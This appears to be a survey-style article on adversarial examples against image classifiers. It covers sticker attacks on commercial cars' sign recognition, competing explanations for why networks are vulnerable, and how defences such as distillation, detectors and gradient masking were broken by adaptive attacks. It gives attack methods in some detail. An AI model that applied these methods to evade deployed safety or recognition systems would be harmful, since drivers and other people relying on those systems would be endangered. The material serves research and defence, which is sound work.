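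### Tests on commercial cars

A car's sign-recognition system contains more than a detector, and its maker keeps the model secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, without access to its model. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which road markings led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. Neither result shows how common such weaknesses are across manufacturers.

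Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a broader test on four unnamed vehicle models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They took published attacks that had already transferred between neural networks in the physical world, computed the patterns on public stand-in networks, and tried to hide stop signs and 25-mph signs from the cars.

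The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and stand-in model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copying is unlikely to explain the gap, because the team's versions of three attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used in the original papers. However, an attack succeeded every time against some functions of some cars.

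Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, until the car has passed it or no longer needs to react to it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the stickers work 90% of the time at each, independently, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a fake sign, because one detection is enough. A fake that fools the system 10% of the time at each of those 20 moments has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 88%, of working at least once.

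Consecutive frames are not independent, but the effect can still be large. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, some reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attacks with full access to the model. Lu's team was therefore right that single-frame errors exaggerate the danger of a hidden stop sign, but the argument does not apply to fake signs. Wang and colleagues' tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs.

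### Incidents outside research

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, including the ones on commercial cars, so none of them is evidence that criminals or vandals use such methods. In the position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues drew on real cases to argue that attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners had therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. In one case, phishing pages evaded a deployed detector through tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

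Such a page is an adversarial example in the broad sense, but its maker didn't need a stand-in model or a gradient, and didn't have to limit the size of the change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes less effort and expertise than computing stickers for it.

The public record probably misses some attacks, especially on cameras. Sharif's team designed its glasses so that the wearer could blame a failed match on chance, and Eykholt's stickers were meant to pass for ordinary vandalism. If either attack succeeded in public, it could look like a routine recognition error. Malware and phishing pages are easier to investigate, because a defender can often recover the file or page and see how it evaded detection.

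## Why do neural networks make these mistakes?

By 2016, researchers could compute an adversarial example in under a second, but they disagreed about why these examples fooled neural networks. This mattered in practice because each explanation suggested a different defense. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on the basic mechanism.

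### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues proposed their low-probability "pockets" to explain how a network could classify new images well yet be so easy to fool. The pockets would be so rare that test images almost never land in one, but so widely scattered that every image has one nearby. Fractions are spread along the number line in the same way, since there is a fraction between any two numbers, but a number picked at random from the line has no chance of being one.

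Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this comparison into a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gives the wrong answer for every fraction. It is always right on randomly chosen numbers, but an attacker can fool it with an arbitrarily small change. Tanay and Griffin asked why training would produce such a strange rule. The only mechanism Szegedy's team had offered was that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

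Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, later showed how something similar can happen in a much simpler model. They fitted polynomials to two labelled points, "minus" at 0 and "plus" at 1. One family of polynomials rose smoothly between the points. Another fitted both points but changed sign many times between them. In a model of the second kind, more training data can make errors rare much faster than it shrinks the worst error. They acknowledged that this does not explain why the same example fools networks with different architectures.

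According to Serban and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio measured the regions where networks give wrong answers and found them relatively large and continuous. This is also evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets.

### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed almost the opposite explanation, that networks are too linear. If an attacker moves every input of a linear model by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the n weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

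ε · m · n.

The max-norm budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by one brightness level, or 1/255. Each change moves the score by only about 0.00004, but together they move it by about 5.9. In a logistic model, this can turn a 95% probability of "yes" into 5%. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. This changes the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

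Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers choose parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested a deep network by moving an image of a 4 steadily farther along the gradient-sign direction. The network's scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly with distance, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances. This suggested that errors fill broad regions that an attacker could reach by moving in roughly the right direction. If so, one perturbation should work on many images, as the universal perturbations of 2016 later did.

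A linear score also becomes more extreme far from the training data. When the team gave a maxout network 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned a probability above 50% to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence falls with distance from a learned centre, never did. Gradient-sign examples fooled the RBF network 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

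Goodfellow's team also used the linear account to explain transfer. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data, and that this classifier is much the same whichever sample of the data one uses. They tested this with examples that had fooled a deep maxout network. When a simple softmax classifier also got such an example wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice among the nine wrong digits. In the same situation, an RBF network agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. That is still far above chance, so some of the agreement may reflect which digits look alike.

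The team also tested two rival ideas. The first was that a network would resist attack if it learned what real digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. A generative model trained this way misread 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of digits altered within a budget of 0.25. The second was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in a group. An ensemble of twelve networks still misread 91.1% of examples designed to fool the whole group and 87.9% of those designed to fool one member.

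### Boundaries that run close to the data

In August 2016, Tanay and Griffin published three objections to the linear account. The first was that adding pixels increases both the effect of a perturbation and the score it has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. However, enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding much information, so the result may not hold for photographs with more real detail.

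The second objection was that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of image whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so to change its answer, an attacker had to turn the right half from black to white, and a person would then agree with the new label.

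Their third objection was that the changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible in the image and look like noise when magnified.

One explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary has to cross the sheet between the two classes, but it can cross at a steep or a shallow angle. Suppose that images have only two features. The first is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, while the second stays within about 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses only the first feature has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. Another classifier adds ten times the second feature to the first, which tilts its boundary to a shallow angle. It labels every ordinary image the same way as the first classifier,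 because the extra term contributes at most about 0.01. But an attacker can change a dog's label by lowering the second feature by just over 0.1. Ordinary test images never have such a value, so measuring accuracy on them would not reveal the weakness.

Tanay and Griffin called this boundary tilting and blamed it on overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. In a second version of the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. When they forced the classifier to label every training image correctly, including the noise, its boundary turned 87 degrees away from the sensible direction. Although the classifier was linear, faint, noise-like changes could then fool it much as they fool GoogLeNet. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees.

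The extension to deep networks rested on analogy, and later evidence for it is mixed. In a test described by Serban and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues removed the features that varied least, but this barely improved robustness. Transfer between networks is also hard to explain this way. Networks that had overfitted separate halves of MNIST should have learned different accidental patterns, yet Szegedy's team found that some adversarial examples fooled both.

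*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the shape of the decision boundary to explain why random noise does so little harm. If the boundary is nearly flat in a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length points straight at it. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classification. For an ImageNet picture this factor is about 400, roughly the ratio between the shifts of 5.9 and 0.015 in the linear example.

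An attacker who can change an image in only a few directions can still do much better than random noise. If he can choose the best perturbation within a random set of m directions, the factor falls to √(d/m). With 1% of the directions, he needs a change only ten times larger than the smallest possible one. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks, with m ranging from a quarter to a hundredth of d, and the average perturbation was within about 10% of the prediction. In one demonstration, they built a perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that made a network label a picture "pineapple".

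The close match suggests that the boundaries near real images are almost flat. Because the theory takes the distance to the boundary as given, it explains why noise is harmless even when the boundary is close, but not why the boundary is close.

### How linear are networks?

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear account directly. The output of a ReLU network changes linearly until one of its units switches on or off, and then the slope changes, so the output along any line between two inputs is made up of linear pieces. The paper's algorithm finds every point on such a line where one piece ends and the next begins. The lines from images to their gradient-sign adversarial examples crossed many pieces. In a normally trained network, the median line contained 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

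The number of pieces mattered because their slopes differed. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so a straight-line estimate from that image was poor. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the core assumption of the linear account.

They had good evidence against the literal form of the linear account. But a gradient-sign attack can succeed without a constant slope, as long as enough of the small changes push the score in the intended direction. This also fits the finding that attacks improve when they recalculate the gradient after each step. In 2020, Serban and colleagues still saw too little evidence to reject the linear account completely, although they accepted that linearity was not the only cause.

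These measurements are also consistent with the flat boundaries that Fawzi's team found, because a score can be very nonlinear even when the boundary is flat. For example, the score could rise with the cube of the distance from the boundary.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Tanay and Griffin had treated the sensitive directions as accidents of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many of them are real patterns in the data. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 and that f(x) is some measurable feature of an image. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. As Barati and colleagues summarise the definition, it is non-robust if

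average of y · f(x) > average of y · f(x + Δ(x)),

where Δ(x) is an adversarial perturbation, and the drop is large enough to make the feature much less useful. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats could be such a feature. A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to ignore it.

Their main experiment separated these patterns from anything a person would recognise. They took a training image, for example of a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this across a training set and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, because only the perturbations matched them. Yet the new network classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained something that also helps to identify real cats.

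This would explain transfer, since different networks trained on similar data can learn the same faint patterns. It is also hard to reconcile with overfitting, because accidental details of one training set should not help with new images. In another experiment, removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate.

Two replies from the same year limited the conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them in the same experiment learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples therefore do not depend on real patterns in the data. Eric Wallace argued that the original experiment was one case of a more general effect, in which a new network can learn a task from another network's mistakes because they carry information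 about what that network learned.

### Many features in few dimensions

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 500 units represents an image as 500 numbers, or a point in 500 dimensions. If each feature had its own direction at right angles to all the others, the layer could hold only 500 features. Networks seem to hold many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it.

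Overlap between features does little harm on ordinary images because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 400 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, "cat" rises by 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2. Many small effects add up, as in the linear account, but here they do so inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features shared directions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

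The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in them. It comes from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, trained to describe the activity of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, as a combination of a few features. More superposition should make this harder, and it was easier for versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attack, which suggests that they have less superposition. Adversarial examples made with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network.

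Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input listed the evidence for several classes and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. This let them recalculate the correct label after an attack and count only real mistakes. When the network had to compress 90 classes into 30 numbers, or 6 into 2, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched those the team had calculated from the overlaps between the compressed classes (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Without compression, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

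In the same task, changing the correlations in the data changed how often attacks transferred between networks with different random starting weights. When the evidence for each class varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes regularly appeared together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. This may be why networks trained on similar photographs share weaknesses.

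The results for image classifiers were weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10's ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the final answer. When this layer had two numbers, the overlaps between features predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16 but attacks still succeeded, so overlap in this layer cannot be the whole cause. Features may also overlap in earlier layers. The team claims only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and accepts that they can have other causes.

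### Which explanations fit together, and what would cure the problem?

Several of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. Small changes can add up across pixels or overlapping features, and small changes are enough because the decision boundary is close. Boundary tilting is compatible with non-robust features if a direction in which images hardly vary still carries a weak but real signal. The clearest conflict is between the claim that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets and the later finding that they occupy broad regions. The other is between the claim that they result from overfitting and the claim that they result from the network learning useful patterns.

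The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are harder to tell apart. Ilyas and colleagues located the fragile patterns in the data, whereas Stevinson's team argues that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also explain the result of the experiment with wrong labels, if perturbations activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

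Goodfellow's team tried to make networks resist attack by making them less linear, using deeper versions of the RBF network, but the versions that resisted attack could not fit their training data well. Sotoudeh and Thakur's results also count against the idea that networks are too linear, since networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance.

The boundary-tilting explanation suggests better regularisation as a defence, but Tanay and Griffin doubted that anyone knew how to apply it to deep networks. A simple penalty on large weights failed even for their linear classifier after they rescaled the data to vary equally in every direction. The classifier misclassified only 1.5% of ordinary digits, yet changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Stevinson's team found that a strong penalty of this kind squeezed a network's features into fewer dimensions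 and made attacks follow the overlaps between them more closely, so it might make networks more vulnerable. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

If non-robust features are the cause, a defender has to remove them from the data or train the network to ignore them, and loses some accuracy because those features are useful. If the main cause is superposition, the network needs more dimensions or has to store fewer features. Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off in that case, because superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one.

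## Why did most early defences fail?

In his October 2016 lecture, Goodfellow showed a slide of twelve failed defences. Some were standard ways to reduce overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and adding noise to the training images. Others included ensembles, new kinds of unit, error-correcting codes and autoencoders (networks that try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier).

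Most of these measures improve a network's behaviour on typical inputs, but an attacker looks for the worst input. If an attacker can raise or lower each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit by a fixed amount, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible perturbations. Training on thousands of noisy copies covers almost none of them, and random noise rarely points towards the decision boundary. Goodfellow and Papernot gave this as one reason why defence is hard in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*: a model has to give good answers for every possible input, although it normally receives very few of them.

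*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) explained why two earlier defences fell short. Double backpropagation trains a network to have small gradients at the training images, but this constrains the network only very close to those images. An autoencoder can remove much of a perturbation, but the autoencoder and the classifier together form a larger network, and an attacker can compute adversarial examples for that larger network.

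Goodfellow's team had already found that learning what real digits look like did not protect a network, and he gave a reason in his lecture. Two models can describe the images about equally well and still put the boundary between the classes in very different places. The usual training objective for such models only weakly favours the one with the better boundary.

### Hiding the gradient

Some defences stopped attacks by hiding the gradient that the attacker would follow, but they left the model's errors in place. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking in their work on black-box attacks.

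Goodfellow and Papernot illustrated the flaw with a thought experiment. In it, a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture. A tiny change to the picture slightly changes these numbers, so an attacker can work out how to make "cat" more likely. The owner then hides the probabilities, and the classifier outputs only "airplane". Now a tiny change almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But the classifier still labels every picture as before, so every adversarial example still works, and the attacker can find one by using the gradient of a stand-in model.

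Researchers often masked gradients by accident. OpenAI suggested that learning algorithms produce gradient masking fairly easily when their training rewards resistance to attack without specifying how to achieve it.

### Defensive distillation

In February 2017, OpenAI counted only two methods, adversarial training and defensive distillation, that had provided a significant defence. Papernot and colleagues had introduced defensive distillation in 2015. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a small one to reproduce its probabilities. In the defensive version, both networks have the same size and structure.

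The method changes the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns the logits z into probabilities. It divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T)).

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For example, if a network has only two labels and the logit for "7" is 2 higher than the logit for "1", the probability of "7" is 88% at a temperature of 1 but only 52.5% at a temperature of 20. Training then has two stages:

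1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, and record the probabilities it gives for every training image.
2. Train a second network on the same images at the same temperature, with the recorded probabilities as its labels.

The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 and uses the second network. Papernot and colleagues hoped that the recorded probabilities would prevent overfitting. An ordinary label identifies a badly written digit only as a 7, whereas a label of 60% "7" and 40% "1" also shows that it resembles a 1. They expected the second network to respond more smoothly to small changes in its input.

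They tested the defence with their saliency-map attack, which could change up to 112 pixels or other input values. For each dataset, they attacked 100 test images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
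| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed the networks' accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points and reduced the gradients that the attack used by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and colleagues took the smaller gradients as evidence that the network was smoother. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

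### Why distillation seemed to work

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed how an attacker could adapt. The original analysis had found that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients if the logits stay the same, but a network trained to give confident answers at a temperature of 100 learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of the ten logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one.

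These large logits hinder the attacker when the temperature returns to 1. In the two-label example, a network trained at a temperature of 100 needs a lead of 200 rather than 2 to give "7" a probability of 88%. At a temperature of 1, the same lead leaves "1" with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. An ordinary 32-bit number can't represent a value that small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes zero, and the attack stops.

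Carlini and Wagner's main remedy was to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the saliency-map attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of images, changing an average of 36 pixels. The modified attack did slightly worse on an ordinary network, succeeding 86% of the time and changing an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner noted that this comparison is not quite fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

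In August, Carlini and Wagner tested their three new attacks on distilled networks. The attacks avoid the problem by working on the logits, and all three succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested. With random targets, distillation increased the average L2 size of the change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase was larger in relative terms, but 0.60 is still a very small change to a picture.

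They also repeated the temperature experiment. The old attack's success rate again fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the size of the change the new L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made the old attack less effective without making the network more robust.

Transfer attacks also worked. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence. When the confidence margin was large enough, nearly all of these examples also fooled the distilled network, although the margin had to be twice as large as for transfer between two ordinary networks. An attacker therefore did not need the distilled network's gradients.

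Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against defensive distillation, and Carlini and Wagner said they did not know why. The attack's failure is weak evidence for the defence, because stronger attacks succeeded every time. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Papernot and his colleagues later extended defensive distillation to address its numerical problems.

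### Detecting adversarial examples

Because adversarial examples were so hard to classify correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. This looks easier, since a detector doesn't have to identify what the original picture showed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them.

Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew only its type and had to train a copy. The attacker's knowledge mattered a lot for a detector by Grosse and colleagues, who had retrained a classifier with an extra label for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the examples made for the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the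 average L2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, even without an adaptive attack, the detector had to reject 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of adversarial examples.

Other detectors relied on quirks of the dataset they were tested on. One used principal component analysis, which breaks images down into patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial MNIST digits contained unusually large amounts of the patterns that varied least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels at the border, which are completely black in nearly every real image but which attacks change slightly. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by not changing those patterns.

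The detector that was hardest to attack used dropout. It ran the network many times, each time switching off different random units, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried a method that had worked on other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then optimised each image to fool many random versions of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time.

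Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took an L2 change about five times as large, but the change was still invisible. An attacker with full knowledge of the network had to work almost as hard as one who relied on transfer. The detector would have looked much better than it was if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt.

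### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, most researchers tested their defences against attacks that take many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the defenders had chosen. The other two of the nine used versions of adversarial training.

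Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes leave this row unchanged, so an attacker can't calculate a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the network's answer, but substituted a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. This reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to zero, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.031. The defence's designers had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80%. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

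Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers said it was "computationally impossible" to attack many more of these variations than they had tested. Athalye and colleagues optimised the perturbation to work on average across random variations, the same method that had produced the turtle classified as a rifle. Their attack reduced the defended network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

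A third group of defences ran an image through so many stages of computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use. One of these, Defense-GAN, used a second network to replace each MNIST digit with a similar one that the network could generate. It was the only one of the seven to partly withstand attack, with 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the digits that the second network could generate, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The remaining protection came from imperfections in its search for replacements.

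Some of the published results already contained clues. An attacker who can use the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't, yet examples transferred from another model had reduced the combined thermometer defence to 67%, well below the 80% it scored under its designers' white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues listed similar warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
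- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Some images survive even when the attacker can change them without limit.

The last of these checks the attack itself. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed, so if it fails, the search must be at fault. But a defence can pass all these checks and still have masked gradients.

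### Testing with an adaptive attack

An attack on a defended network can fail because the network makes fewer errors within the budget, or because the defence makes its errors harder to find. The tester can't tell which by using an older attack, since its designer didn't know how the defence would affect the attack's search. The tester therefore has to design an adaptive attack, which accounts for how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues added that the tester must do this after the defender has fixed every detail, and that any later change to the defence requires a new attack.

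Testers can also overestimate robustness by reporting each attack's results separately. A network is robust on an image only if no attack within the budget can fool it. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both fools the network on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommended taking the best attack for each image.

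Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already faced some form of adaptive attack, and substantially reduced the accuracy or detection rate of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

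Several of the thirteen defences revived ideas from Goodfellow's 2016 list, including ensembles, error-correcting codes and new kinds of unit. The defence based on error-correcting codes computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients unstable when run on a computer. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately masked gradients. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so that even a tiny change to the image could make the network's output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 13.1% to zero. For a version with adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%, so the defence had destroyed the benefit of that training.

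Another defence detected adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the logits changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues observed that ordinary attacks tend to produce images that are either unusually close to a decision boundary or unusually confidently classified, which makes them easy to detect. They therefore altered each image until its logits matched those of a real picture from another class. Once they had made this attack work under random noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

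These attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The difficult part was deciding which part of the defence to target and what to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this cannot be fully automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack can therefore show that a defence is weak, but passing it does not prove that the defence is strong. Tramèr and colleagues also did not rule out that some of the underlying ideas could help in another form, if a defence using them survived a strong adaptive test.

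In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed how easily a basic mistake could still get published. He took a defence that had recently appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, and ran its authors' code. The classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but under the authors' attack, its accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy is moving in the wrong direction, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

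In 2025, many language-model defences that had appeared to work also failed when tested against adaptive attacks. For systems that handle both images and text, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that no defence yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

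## How much does training on adversarial examples help?

Unlike defensive distillation, adversarial training is still used in the most robust image classifiers. It alters an image in a way that should make the network misclassify it, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. Szegedy's team tried this in 2013, but it became practical only with the fast gradient sign method.

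*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* mixed ordinary and adversarial training in one objective:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

Here J(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with the label y. The term weighted by α is the ordinary loss, and the other term is the loss on the one-step adversarial example. Goodfellow and his colleagues set α to 0.5, so both counted equally. The program recalculates the adversarial examples as the weights change during training.

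On MNIST, with each pixel changed by at most 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped. The error rate on adversarial examples was 86.2% after training with noise that moved every pixel by the full 0.25, and 90.4% after training with noise that moved each pixel by a random amount up to that limit.

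Examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. That was slightly more often than examples made with the trained network's own gradient, which was a warning sign that this gradient was masked.

### ImageNet and label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to Inception v3 on ImageNet, using 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely label. They chose each example's budget at random, up to 16 brightness levels, because a network trained with a single budget became robust only to that budget.

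The training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. The table shows accuracy on altered images by the maximum change allowed, measured in brightness levels.

| Attack (least likely label) | Network | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step | Adversarially trained | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
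| Many steps | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps | Adversarially trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

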